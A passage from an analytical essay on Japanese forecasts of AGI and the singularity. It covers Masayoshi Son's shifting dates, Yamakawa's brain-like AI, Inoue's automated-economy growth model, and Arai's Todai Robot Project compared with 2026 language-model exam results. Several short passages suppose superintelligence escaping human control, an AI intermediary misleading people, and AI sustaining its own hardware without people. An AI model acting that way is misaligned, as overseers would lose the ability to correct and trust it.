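Even among brains alone or chips alone, a higher count of neurons or transistors does not guarantee greater ability. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. A flash memory chip can contain hundreds of billions of transistors, more than the number of neurons in a human brain, but it only stores data. A processor's abilities depend on its program, so the same chip may run a weak language model one year and a very capable one the next.

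Son said in 2017 that people's brains have had the same number of neurons for thousands of years, while chips would have a million times more switches in thirty years, so "I think they [will] be smarter than us". Like Kurzweil in his calculation for 2045, Son predicted intelligence from hardware without accounting for software.

### What an IQ of 10,000 would mean

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2017, Son predicted that his future chip would have an IQ of 10,000 by 2047, compared with about 200 for the greatest human geniuses. "In 30 years I believe this is going to become a reality," he said. He added that a chip in a shoe would be smarter than the person wearing it.

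An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Son's 2015 slides at first use this scale properly, with an axis that runs from 55 to 145 in steps of 15, but then jump to AI at 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the top person among eight billion should be a little over six standard deviations above the average, with an IQ of about 195. Higher scores have no meaning because there is nobody left to compare with. The slides also give Leonardo da Vinci an IQ of 205 and Albert Einstein 190, although Leonardo died centuries before anyone devised an IQ test and Einstein has no known score.

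An IQ of 200 is also not twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 100, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. According to Sabin, Son based his prediction on comparing neurons with transistors, but an IQ can't be calculated from such a count. In the slides, transistors outnumber brain cells 100,000 to 1 in 2040, while the IQ rises a hundredfold.

Son later changed what he meant by 10,000. In 2017 it was an IQ score, a hundred times the human average if one treats IQ as an amount. By 2023 he was talking about AI 10,000 times smarter than people, which on the same reading is a hundred times the 2017 figure. Neither version describes a task that a machine could pass or fail, so nobody will be able to tell in 2047 whether the chip has reached it.

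### From thirty years to two

Son has moved his predicted dates closer in almost every speech. At SoftBank's conference in October 2023, he predicted AGI in less than ten years, according to Fortune (2023). Sam Silverman reported in *Entrepreneur* that Son expected this AGI to be ten times smarter than the "total intelligence of humankind" and superintelligence to follow within twenty years.

In June 2024 Son predicted that superintelligence was ten years away. *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024) reports that he expected AGI in three to five years. The trade site AI News quoted him as saying that AI could be "one to 10 times smarter than humans" by 2030 and "10,000 times smarter" by 2035. Son had made superintelligence his life's purpose, and the headline of *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) quotes him as saying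 "I am super serious about it." That October he shortened his AGI forecast to two or three years, according to the software company SmartSuite, which cited Bloomberg.

In June 2026 Son shortened his forecast for superintelligence, telling CNBC, "Now, I say it's coming in the next two years" (Quartz, 2026). According to *"Superintelligence" Is Coming Soon!*, Chen Youjia's summary of the interview for a Taiwanese financial site, Son expected AI to surpass people in 70 to 80 percent of fields within those two years. In those fields, he thought AI might be about ten times as good as an average person.

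| When Son spoke | AGI | Superintelligence | How far AI would exceed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | no separate date | by 2047 | a chip with an IQ of 10,000 |
| October 2023 | by 2033 | by 2043 | AGI 10 times, superintelligence 10,000 times |
| June 2024 | 2027 to 2029 | about 2035 | AGI up to 10 times, superintelligence 10,000 times |
| June 2026 | no separate date | by 2028 | about 10 times, in 70 to 80 percent of fields |

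Much of the apparent seven-year advance in the last row may come from a change in definition. In 2024 Son described AGI as a genius with up to ten times the ability of an average person, and expected it between 2027 and 2029. The machine he described for 2028 is close to that, and it need not cover every field. If this is what he now means by superintelligence, his forecast has hardly moved since 2024. Such a machine is also much more likely to exist in 2028 than one 10,000 times smarter than people.

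Son's reasoning has changed more than his forecast. In the interview, he no longer counted transistors. He said he had learned from Sam Altman and OpenAI's engineers that "a model is designing" a future model, and that engineers would eventually be unable to keep up. This is Good's argument, which is better than the comparison with brain cells. But the public evidence supported less than Son claimed. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models and pointed instead to GPT-5.3-Codex, early versions of which had helped to diagnose their own training runs, manage deployment and evaluate test results. That work saves engineers a good deal of time, but it does not amount to designing a successor.

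Son also said that in 2024, when he publicly forecast superintelligence in ten years, he privately expected it in four. He said he gave the longer figure to avoid frightening people. This makes his record hard to assess, because his published forecasts may reflect what he thought people would accept as well as what he believed.

### What each man stood to gain

Saito's 2017 slides name five of his companies, which together developed processors, memory, cooling systems and AI hardware. PEZY's group had built six liquid-cooled supercomputers and lent five to national research institutes. He told the 2015 conference that a nation's power would one day equal the capability of its supercomputers. Officials who believed this had strong reason to fund the kind of machine he made. He also asked for money when he forecast exascale by 2020, and making the forecast conditional on funding would let him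 blame the funders if he missed the date.

Son's financial interest is much larger. In explaining how chips would overtake brains, he said, "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM" (Fortune, 2017). Arm designs processors, so SoftBank earns more if people put chips into everything, including shoes. SoftBank put $500 million into OpenAI in October 2024. Two years later its total had reached $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13 percent, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report on its results. In his *CEO Message* (2026), Son added plans for a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio and a 5-gigawatt one in France, as well as the purchase of the Swiss company ABB's robotics business. He wants SoftBank's net assets to grow from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, or nearly 18 percent a year.

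Saito and Son had a financial interest in predicting that the technology would arrive soon, since they could hardly have raised money by announcing that it was fifty years away. This doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Son has risked a fortune on his, which suggests that he believes it, and he had already halved his estimate for superintelligence before SoftBank bought into OpenAI. But the interest also affects what the two men count as evidence. When Son cites Altman on how fast OpenAI is moving, he is a major shareholder repeating what the head of the company told him, and both gain if investors are impressed. In 2010 Son told shareholders, "We are not futurists," and explained that the aim was to carry out the vision, not to predict accurately.

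Son also describes superintelligence differently on different occasions. In the June 2026 message to investors, he called it "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution". A month later, at SoftBank's conference in Tokyo, he said that the age of humans as the highest form of life on Earth would end and that nobody could stop it, according to wallstreetONLINE's *SoftBank-Chef Son* (2026). By October, he was warning that it could be "super dangerous", as Constantin's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (2026) reported.

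Investors have become less willing to back Son's forecast. Son told shareholders in June that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI", according to a Reuters report cited by Tangermann (2026) in *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It's "Blasphemy*. By November SoftBank's shares had fallen more than 50 percent from their June record, and the company reported a quarterly loss of ¥1.12 trillion. ETV Bharat's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026) attributed the fall in the shares to worries about debt and uncertain returns. SoftBank also lost ¥597 billion by changing its orders for power equipment meant for American data centres, according to Hammer (2026) in *7 Milliarden US-Dollar Verlust*. SoftBank's troubles are poor evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because the company could go bankrupt a year before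 then, or a rival of OpenAI could build it.

Son's own business projections imply ordinary economic growth. At the July conference he estimated that AI would earn about $46 trillion a year by 2040, or 20 percent of the world's output. The world economy would then be worth $230 trillion, roughly twice its present size. That takes growth of less than 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which is about the rate of the past twenty years. If a superintelligence began designing ever better successors in 2028, twelve years of its work should speed up the whole economy. Son's investment case depends on AI taking a large share of an economy that grows at its usual pace, so it would work just as well without a singularity.

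## Hiroshi Yamakawa and Tomohiro Inoue: brain-like AI and an automated economy

In March 2015 the AI researchers Hiroshi Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise and the economist Tomohiro Inoue published *Artificial General Intelligence Will Bring About the Technological Singularity*. Saito and Son based their forecasts on chips, but Yamakawa also had a plan for the software, which was to build AGI by following the layout of the human brain. His group expected to succeed around 2030. Inoue worked out how such machines would affect the economy and concluded that growth would get faster every year. The 2030 date may prove about right, but the strongest AI systems of 2026 were not built by following the brain's layout. Inoue's mathematics is sound, but his conclusion holds only if machines replace people completely, which he expected to happen well after AGI arrives.

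### A learning module for each part of the brain

Yamakawa had worked on neural networks since graduate school, and from about 2007 he took part in experiments on the intuition of *shogi* (Japanese chess) players. In 2013 he began discussing with Yutaka Matsuo and Yuji Ichisugi, a researcher at a national institute, whether brain-like AI had become feasible. They started a study group, and the chairman of the internet company Dwango came to its third meeting. Dwango then set up an AI laboratory with Yamakawa as its director. In 2015 the group founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

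Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, starts from a practical difficulty. Engineers can combine learning methods in far more ways than they could ever try. The brain is a working example of general intelligence, so imitating its structure rules out most of the combinations. The work goes in four steps:

1. Researchers map the brain's circuits and the connections between them.
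2. They propose a computing function for each circuit that fits its anatomy.
3. Programmers write a module for each function, often using machine learning, and connect the modules as the map shows.
4. They check the software against findings about the brain, and merge modules that different projects have built for the same region.

The map's smallest unit is a group of neurons of one type in one place. Yamakawa thought that a map of large regions such as the hippocampus would give programmers too little guidance, while modelling the chemistry inside each neuron would take too much computing. His standard example is the basal ganglia, a region that helps choose actions. One group of cells there estimates how valuable each action is. Another sends a dopamine signal, which corresponds to the error signal in reinforcement learning, the difference between predicted and actual reward. A programmer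 can write both modules from the diagram without knowing any neuroscience.

Whole-brain emulation, a different and much harder project, would copy all of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections into a computer. In his slides for a 2018 lecture, *How Will AI Change the Economy of the Future?*, Inoue put the era of emulation after 2120.

Koichi Takahashi, the initiative's vice-chairman, acknowledged that much of this was conjecture. According to Hitachi's report on the 2016 event, he said that the brain divides into modules at a large scale but not clearly at a small one. He also said it was unclear whether each region does a job that a programmer could define, and whether connecting a set of learning modules would produce anything like human thought.

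### The 2030 target

The initiative's forecast was fairly cautious at first. In *The Second Great Divergence* (2016), Inoue reported its view that the research would have a clear prospect of success by 2030. But at the event that summer, people were said to expect the architecture to be complete by about 2030. In the Future of Life Institute's April 2017 interview, *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*, Yamakawa was asked about the chances of human-level AGI within ten years. He said that the average estimate of people involved in the initiative was 2030.

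No calculation supports that average, and people who join an organisation to build AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. But Yamakawa had a reason for thinking the time had come. According to Dentsu-ho, he argued at the 2015 singularity conference that deep learning had supplied a missing piece. Computers had long been good at adult skills such as calculation and bad at seeing and moving, which children learn first. Deep learning let them start with those early skills, as children do. In 2017 he added that it could partly explain about half of the 14 billion neurons in the human neocortex. This is a reason for optimism, but a partial explanation of half the neurons gives little idea of how long the rest will take.

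In an earlier interview, Dentsu-ho's *When AI Surpasses Humankind, What Will Happen?* (2015), he gave no year for the singularity but expected the first AGI to resemble a human brain. Once it had designed a superintelligence, and that had designed another, humans would no longer direct the process, and the later machines might not resemble the brain at all. People working with AI would speed up technology in stages before machines could do the work alone, so he expected the singularity to last several years or even more than a decade. He hoped for a "soft" singularity that people would notice only once it was over, perhaps because more of their neighbours had stopped working.

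By 2017 he expected the later part of this era to go quickly. He told the Future of Life Institute that an AGI could do the job of an AI researcher, and that developers could then run large numbers of such AGIs day and night.

### Whether AGI needed the brain as a guide

The developers of large language models avoided Yamakawa's difficulty without a map of the brain. They trained ever larger versions of one fairly simple design, the transformer, on ever more text. Training shaped the internal division of labour, so nobody had to decide which part would handle memory and which would handle planning. Yamakawa had mentioned in 2021 that a computer might search for designs automatically, but he thought the necessary computing power was out of reach for the time being. Training a transformer differs from such a search because people choose the overall design, but it also replaces human design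 work with computing, which companies proved willing to pay for.

The brain inspired artificial neural networks, but AI research has drawn very little on the detailed wiring diagram on which Yamakawa's approach depends. Progress on that approach has been slow. By 2025, twelve years after the study group began, language models had been in everyday use for more than two years, but Ichisugi, Naoto Takahashi (not the RIKEN researcher of the same surname) and colleagues were still designing their system in *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture that acquires control programs*. A set of learned rules at the system's centre plays the role of the prefrontal cortex and controls the flow of information between the other parts. The team had tested the parts separately and thought they could combine them.

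Yamakawa's side could reply that language models are not AGI and will not become AGI by getting larger. The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who chaired the 2012 conference that drew Yamakawa into the field, takes this view. Goertzel writes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that predicting the next word could in theory lead to superhuman intelligence given unlimited resources, but not with the resources people have. He thinks transformers may be a valuable component of an AGI without being its main architecture.

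Goertzel may be right that something is missing. Bostrom complains that current AI cannot keep learning, an ability that the hippocampus gives people. But engineers could provide it with a memory system unlike the hippocampus, just as they built aircraft without flapping wings. After the last few years, the burden of proof is on those who think AGI needs the brain as a guide. They would have to find an ability that the brain's layout provides and other designs cannot practically match.

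Yamakawa has continued with the approach. In 2023 he and his colleagues, including Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi, published *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*, where BRA stands for "brain reference architecture", the map and its proposed functions. But he has changed his view of the purpose of brain-like AI. In *Human Brain-like AI as a Bridge between Superintelligence and Humankind* (2024), he expected AGI and superintelligence to appear in various forms, and doubted that people could keep them under control. He proposed that people and superintelligences should recognise each other's dignity and adjust to each other, and that an AI that thinks like a human, but nearly as fast as a superintelligence, could help them trust each other.

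Brain-like AI could serve this purpose without arriving first. This role develops one of his original arguments, made in 2017, that people would find it easier to communicate with a machine designed to think like them. *The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence*, which he wrote with Yoshimasa Tawatsuji and which the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence lists under that title, evidently pursues the same idea. But a machine that is easy to understand may still be untrustworthy. People deceive one another even though they all have human brains, and a go-between that understood both sides would be well placed to mislead either.

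In his latest known forecast with a date, from July 2024, Yamakawa thought it reasonable to expect AI to surpass human intelligence within a decade, by 2034 (Yamakawa 2024, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*). This deadline is later than the 2030 target, but that target was only for AI that equals people. The two forecasts are compatible, so his view of how such AI will be built has changed much more clearly than his view of when. If Demis Hassabis is right to expect AGI around 2030, the date chosen by Yamakawa's group will have been about right, but other people will have built the AGI using a different approach.

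### An economy without workers

Inoue studied computer science and worked for an IT company before he became a macroeconomist at Komazawa University. His argument about growth does not depend on how developers build AGI. It starts from a standard equation, the Cobb–Douglas production function, for an economy that needs both machines and people:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, often about one third, measures how much capital contributes. If an economy doubles both its machines and its workers, output doubles. In Inoue's example, two machines and five workers make three cars, so four machines and ten workers make six. But doubling only the machines raises output by 26 percent when α is one third, because each worker has twice as many machines to attend to.

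This is why growth eventually slows. Doubling the number of machines also doubles the spending needed to replace those that wear out. An economy that keeps adding machines eventually spends all its investment on replacements, and after that it grows only if technology improves or the workforce expands. Inoue's explanation was that China, India and post-war Japan grew fast because they had not yet reached this point, while Japan and the United States today grow by 1 or 2 percent a year because they have.

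If machines can do everything that people do, labour drops out of the equation:

Y = A × K

Doubling the machines now doubles output, however many there are. Machines make more machines, and the returns never diminish. Inoue's slides for Japan's communications ministry, *Work in the Future Society of 2050* (2026), add two assumptions. People invest a fixed share s of output while a share δ of the capital wears out each year, so dK/dt = sY − δK. Technology improves at a constant rate g. The growth rate of output t years after the change is then

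s × A(0) × e^(gt) − δ + g

The first term keeps rising because better technology makes each machine produce more, and therefore pays for more new machines. So growth never settles.

For example, an economy with a constant workforce might invest 26 percent of its output, lose 5 percent of its capital a year and improve its technology by 1 percent a year. With α at one third, growth settles at 1.5 percent a year and the capital is worth four years of output. If machines then take over all the work without changing output at first, A(0) is one quarter and growth starts at 0.26 × 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.01, or 2.5 percent. The table shows what happens next, and includes a second case in which technology improves by 3 percent a year from the takeover onwards.

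| Years after the takeover | People still needed | Machines alone, technology +1% a year | Machines alone, technology +3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 12% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 14% | 129% |

Output in the third column follows a double-exponential curve, so even this economy has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

The example also shows that full automation alone produces a rather slow explosion. If technology improves at 1 percent a year, growth after fifty years is below the 7 to 10 percent that Inoue gives for the fast-growing Asian economies. Faster technical progress makes far more difference. In Inoue's 2018 slides, people still did research and development in an otherwise workerless economy, but in *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?* (Inoue 2025), machines automate scientific research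 too. His most dramatic conclusions therefore depend on the same kind of feedback as Good's argument, but applied to all of science rather than to machine design.

Inoue did not think that people would automatically benefit. In a 2017 version of the argument, he calculated that if AGI can fully replace labour, the employment rate and labour's share of income both approach zero, while the capital owners' share approaches 100 percent. He has long proposed a basic income, for example ¥70,000 a month per person. A basic income would also address a weakness in his growth forecast, which describes what the economy could produce but does not account for demand. Companies will not keep building more factories if people have no money to spend, and Inoue warned that demand might fall so far behind supply that the economy would enter a deep deflationary slump.

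Inoue also predicted that countries' economies would diverge. He called this the "second great divergence", after the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's term for the period when industrial Europe pulled ahead of Asia. Matsuda made the same prediction, but Inoue gave a mechanism for it. An economy whose growth rate keeps rising would get further ahead of one with constant growth every year, though a country that adopted the machines later would start to accelerate too.

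### Inoue's dates

Inoue took his original date for AGI from the initiative. In his 2016 book, he put it at around 2030 and predicted serious unemployment. The title of an October 2015 magazine article warned that only a tenth of the population would be able to work in thirty years' time.

He has since given a more detailed order of events in *Why Will Direction Work Increase Explosively in the AI Age?* (2025). He wrote that AGI in 2027 would not be surprising, citing two well-known forecasts by former OpenAI researchers. He expected general-purpose robots to follow in the 2030s. Office workers would lose their jobs first because software is cheap to copy, whereas a company has to buy, install and maintain each robot. Japan already had too many people looking for office work. General clerical jobs had about one vacancy for every three applicants, while construction had five vacancies per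 applicant.

In the 2026 slides, he returned AGI to about 2030, with a question mark, and kept the robots in the 2030s. He moved AGI later even though he had made its definition easier to meet. In 2025 it had to do most computer tasks at least as well as the average specialist in each, but in 2026 it only had to do most of what an average worker can do on a computer. One would expect the opposite changes from someone carried away by the latest models. By 2050, he expects only a small minority to work, in creative jobs, management or personal care, while most people build their lives around hobbies, families and play.

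The forecast for 2050 is too distant to check. Inoue's early evidence includes fewer openings for young programmers in the United States and for middle-aged ones in Japan. In China, illustrators for video games now correct pictures that AI has drawn, for much less pay. These cases fit his account of who would suffer first, but also an ordinary wave of automation in which the workers eventually find other jobs.

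### Whether hard tasks hold growth down

Inoue's equation assumes that machines can replace people completely, and many economists doubt that this is the right way to describe automation. A 2026 policy note from ShanghaiTech University on AI and the economy contrasts two positions. Anton Korinek and others argue that recursive self-improvement could lead to explosive growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models an economy with "weak links", in which the tasks that machines do badly hold back everything else.

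The table shows how much this choice affects total output. X is the amount of work that machines do, and Z is the amount that only people can do. Both start at 1, then X rises while Z stays the same.

| Machine work (X) | Machines can replace people: (X + Z) / 2 | Cobb–Douglas: √(XZ) | Weak links: 2 / (1/X + 1/Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 31.6 | 2.0 |

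In the last column, output can at most double, even with infinite machine work. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs somebody to perform the operations.

History supports the economists who stress bottlenecks. Inoue's own slides show workers moving from mechanised farms to factories, and then to services, each time demand for the cheaper product reached its limit. Growth in the richest countries stayed near 2 percent through two centuries of automation. Inoue replies that earlier machines could do only one job, so displaced workers always had somewhere to go, whereas AGI would take over the next job before they could move into it. This is a serious answer, because a general machine would address every bottleneck at once, but it holds only if the machine can do the remaining tasks.

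Inoue himself gives reasons to think that AI can't replace all labour. He argues that today's AI copies only some features of the brain, so it lacks human sensations and can judge a new product only from existing data. Someone with an itch they can't reach might invent the back-scratcher and try it to see if it works, but an AI would have to learn about the itch from a person. He also thinks that people will have to keep making the important decisions as long as AI might run out of control. If he is right about either point, some labour will always remain in the production function. His 2016 paper goes from machines replacing most labour to an equation with no labour in it, and the weak-links column shows how much difference that step can make.

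He can still expect very large gains before the remaining human work becomes a limit. In one of his examples, a director and fifty illustrators take a year to make an animated film. One day the director will be able to make it alone with AI in a little over a month, which raises output per person several hundredfold. After that, the time spent directing limits output, so growth continues only if AI takes over more of the directing too.

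Inoue's timetable has a further problem, because the 2026 slides show growth taking off when AGI appears in about 2030, but AGI by his definition only does work on a computer. Machines cannot replace all labour until robots can cook, build and cut hair. Inoue lists five reasons why a robot hairdresser is difficult, including that every head is different and a bad cut cannot be undone. He also expects small companies and poorer countries to buy robots slowly because of the cost. On his dates, robots will not be widespread until the late 2030s at the earliest, so the labour-free economy cannot start before then.

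For the intervening years, models of partial automation are more useful. The economist Kyoji Fukao and two colleagues built one for Japan in 2040 in *AI and Robot Technology and Changes in the Structure of Production* (2025). It allows for falling robot prices and differences between large and small firms. Slides on the study from RIETI, a government research institute, show Japan's private capital stock growing by 30 percent by 2040, even with the brisk investment that business leaders and the government are aiming for. The study shows that growth can look ordinary while machines take over much of the work, but it does not test Inoue's theory because it does not model full automation.

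Inoue explains in his 2016 paper that farming societies stayed poor partly because nobody could produce more land. Even an economy of perfect robots would need land, ore and energy, which robots cannot make. Suppose these resources are fixed and have an exponent of only 0.05 in a Cobb–Douglas function. Growth then settles again, but at the rate of technological improvement, g, divided by 0.05. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 20 percent a year, though it takes more than a century to get there. If other inputs cannot make up for a shortage of these resources, growth stops far sooner. So a scarce input rules out growth that accelerates forever, but it may allow growth much faster than any country has known.

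Yamakawa's 2024 paper on AI's survival is relevant to the same question. He asked what AI would need to keep its own hardware going without people, and listed 21 technologies, including self-repair, a supply of spare parts, energy and the running of chip factories. Inoue's capital would need roughly the same abilities to reproduce itself. Yamakawa concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at the current level of technology, though help from people could shorten this greatly. The estimate is weak because he got the difficulty ratings from language models and did not account for how much AI might speed up the research. But the list is a better guide than the date of AGI to when Inoue's second equation could apply, because the economy still needs labour to reproduce its machines as long as chip factories need people to run them.

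## Noriko Arai and Toru Nishigaki: why they expect no singularity

Yamakawa and Inoue expected machines to match people at nearly every kind of work, and argued mainly about how and when. Two of Japan's best-known critics of the singularity deny that computers can do this. Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, argues that computers cannot grasp meaning because they only calculate. Toru Nishigaki, an information scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo, argues that only living things have rules and purposes of their own. From 2011 Arai led a project to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. The project gave up that goal in 2016 because the program read too poorly. In 2026 language models outscored the university's best applicants. Arai was therefore wrong about what statistical programs can do, but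 exam scores cannot show whether a machine understands what it reads or could improve itself.

### A robot for the University of Tokyo

Arai came to AI from mathematical logic, after a law degree in Japan and a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Illinois, according to the Japanese edition of NIRA's 2015 interviews. Her project, "Can a Robot Get into the University of Tokyo?", became known abroad as the Todai Robot Project, after the university's Japanese abbreviation. It aimed for a high score on the national multiple-choice exam by 2016 and admission to the university by 2021. Arai later wrote that she had never expected the program to get in. She wanted to find out what AI could and couldn't do before companies began replacing office workers with it.

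The "robot" was a set of separate programs that teams from universities and companies built for different subjects. The history program looked up the terms of each statement in textbooks and Wikipedia to judge whether the statement was true. The mathematics program translated each problem from Japanese into formal logic, and computer algebra software then solved it. The English program, from the telecoms company NTT, used word patterns from large collections of text to pick the most likely answer. The Japanese-language program mostly compared the wording of each answer with that of the passage.

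The programs took a commercial mock exam every year. Japanese schools report results as a standard score with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Year | Points | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 387 of 900 | 45.1 |
| 2014 | 386 of 900 | 47.3 |
| 2015 | 511 of 950 | 57.8 |
| 2016 | 525 of 950 | 57.1 |

The 2015 jump overstates the program's improvement, because the project switched to another company's exam, which a broader range of students took. A score of 57 still put the program in about the top quarter of test takers. In interviews held before the 2015 result came out and published in NIRA's *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Arai said the program had an 80 percent chance of getting into 80 percent of Japan's private universities with a good choice of subjects. She expected its score to reach 53, a level at which she thought AI might replace about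 30 percent of office workers. She said society would look different depending on whether the score passed 55 or came close to 60.

The University of Tokyo required a score well above 70. In 2016 the program scored 66.3 in world history, but 49.7 in Japanese, 50.5 in written English and 36.2 in English listening. On a separate mock of the university's own mathematics exam for science applicants, it scored 76.2, better than about 99 percent of test takers. The program did very well on questions it could translate into logic but poorly on those that required it to follow a conversation or an essay.

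That November the project stopped trying for admission. Arai had concluded that more data and faster computers would not fix the program's poor reading, and she turned to testing how well children read. In one question, pupils read a sentence listing where Buddhism, Christianity and Islam had spread, and had to choose the religion that had spread to Oceania. The answer was in the sentence, but only 62 percent of junior high school pupils chose it. Arai suspected that many of them were picking out keywords, much as her program did. If so, poor reading did not distinguish machines from people as clearly as her theory required.

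### Logic, probability and statistics

Arai made her full argument in a 2018 bestseller, *AI vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks*. She defined the singularity strictly, as the point at which an AI equal to the human mind creates one more capable than itself without any human help. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. A computer only calculates, so it can handle only what people can express in mathematics.
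2. Mathematics has found three ways to express human thought, which are logic, probability and statistics.
3. Much of what people mean does not fit into any of the three.
4. A computer therefore cannot understand meaning, and cannot equal the human mind.
5. Without a machine that equals the mind, the chain of self-improvement never starts.

Her example for the third step was the difference between "I like you" and "I like curry". The two sentences have the same form, and she thought mathematicians were very far from being able to express how the two kinds of liking differ. She also asked Siri for good Italian restaurants nearby and then for bad ones, and got much the same list. She had told NIRA in 2015 that deep learning was something like principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that summarises data by finding the few directions in which they vary most. She thought it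 would never lead to an understanding of meaning, however high the exam scores went.

The argument has a gap between its second and third steps. Mathematicians may have no formula for liking, but developers don't need one. They train a language model to predict the next word, and what follows "I like you" in real text differs a good deal from what follows "I like curry". Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's predictions reflect the difference. The finished model is still mathematical and statistical, but no person could have written it. The comparison with principal component analysis also understates what deep learning can do. Principal component analysis can only add up weighted inputs, whereas a deep network passes its results through many layers that are not simple sums, so it can represent far more complicated patterns.

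Arai could accept all this and still doubt that prediction would ever be good enough to answer exam questions, which was a reasonable position in 2016. It began to look weaker in 2019, when NTT's researchers applied a new kind of language model, trained on a huge amount of text, to that year's national English exam. The model got 185 of 200 points on the written paper, for a standard score of 64.1, while the 2016 program had got 95 of 200 on its mock exam. Within three years of the project's retreat, more statistics had fixed much of the reading problem.

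### What language models scored

The University of Tokyo scores applicants out of 550, with 110 points for the multiple-choice national Common Test and 440 for the university's own written exams. According to the university's *Scores of Successful Applicants* (2025), the lowest successful total that year was 368.67 in Science III, the track that leads to medicine, and between 313 and 337 in the other five tracks.

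LifePrompt, a Tokyo startup, has run the longest series of tests, and has tested AI on university entrance exams since July 2023. Its head, Satoshi Endo, describes its business in his slides as helping companies adopt AI, so the company benefits from impressive results. But teachers from Kawai Juku, a large cram school, marked the 2026 written answers. The table's Common Test results come from Inquirer's *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*, and its University of Tokyo results come from The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026). All the models are OpenAI's.

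| Year | Model | Common Test | University of Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 66% | below the pass mark |
| 2025 | o1 | 91% | passed for the first time |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97% | 503 of 550 in science, 452 in humanities |

The best human applicants in 2026 scored 453 in science and 434 in humanities. GPT-5.2's science total would also have beaten the 2025 top score of 473. The model also outscored the best applicants to Kyoto University's law and medical faculties.

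ChatGPT improved most in mathematics. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) gives 38 points out of 120 on the mathematics paper for science applicants in 2025 and full marks a year later. It also quotes a company official who said that ChatGPT had been outside the passing range "last year", but the same official counted two years from failure to the top score, which would put the failure in 2024. Nine years before ChatGPT's weak 2025 mathematics result, Arai's program had ranked near the top on a mock of the same exam by translating problems into logic. But that method worked only for problems that fit its formal language, while GPT-5.2 took every subject.

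The Kawai Juku teachers also marked two rival models. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 496 in science and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed in every track. GPT-5.2 did badly in one subject, world history, where it got 25 percent. The markers found that its answers contained the facts but connected them poorly, and some exceeded the length limit. Gemini got 80 percent on the same exam, so GPT-5.2's low score is weak evidence for the failure of understanding that Arai predicted.

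Nagase, the company behind the rival cram school Toshin, ran its own test on the days of the exam and described it in *Latest AI Passes the Science III Level* (2026). Toshin's staff gave three AI models the questions as soon as each exam ended, before answers could spread online, and marked the results against model answers they had written the same day. All three got more than 80 percent in both science and humanities, and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to 90. The usual pass mark is about 60 percent. GPT-5.2 came last, although it had beaten Google's and Anthropic's models in science in LifePrompt's test. The Google and Anthropic models were newer versions this time and different teachers marked the answers, so the ranking is much less certain than the fact that all three passed.

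The Toshin staff found two weaknesses. The models had trouble with diagrams, and when a question asked for a drawing of a region on a plane, Claude worked out the formulas but could not draw it. In Japanese history, applicants have to read an old document and explain it in the terms historians use, but the models tended only to summarise it. The models worked very quickly, taking a minute or two for a history paper and less than 20 minutes for mathematics.

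### What the scores refute

Arai argues that machines do not understand, cannot do certain tasks and cannot improve themselves. The exam results bear directly only on the claim about tasks, and they come close to refuting it. Arai chose this exam to measure what AI could do, and attributed her program's failure to the limits of logic, probability and statistics. Language models rely on the same mathematics and pass the exam. Her first premise may be true, but it does not support the conclusion she drew from it.

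Arai has made no known public reply to the 2026 results. She could argue that the models have read decades of past exam papers with their solutions. Satoshi Kurihara, the Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar argument in Inquirer's *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. He said that AI is good at absorbing existing data, so its high scores are as natural as a calculator's speed, and that people are still better at creating new value. The models have seen far more practice questions than any applicant. But the questions of February 2026 were new, and a calculator needs somebody to read the problem and decide what to calculate. Arai thought machines couldn't read the problem. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had no known solution to absorb, which also makes it hard to maintain that people are better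 at creating new value in mathematics.

An exam samples only a narrow range of tasks. A student who gets into medical school will probably be able to learn to examine a patient, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A model with the same marks may lack abilities that examiners take for granted. For example, Arai's forecast about jobs treated a standard score of 60 as a turning point. The models of 2026 score far higher, yet companies still employ most of their office staff.

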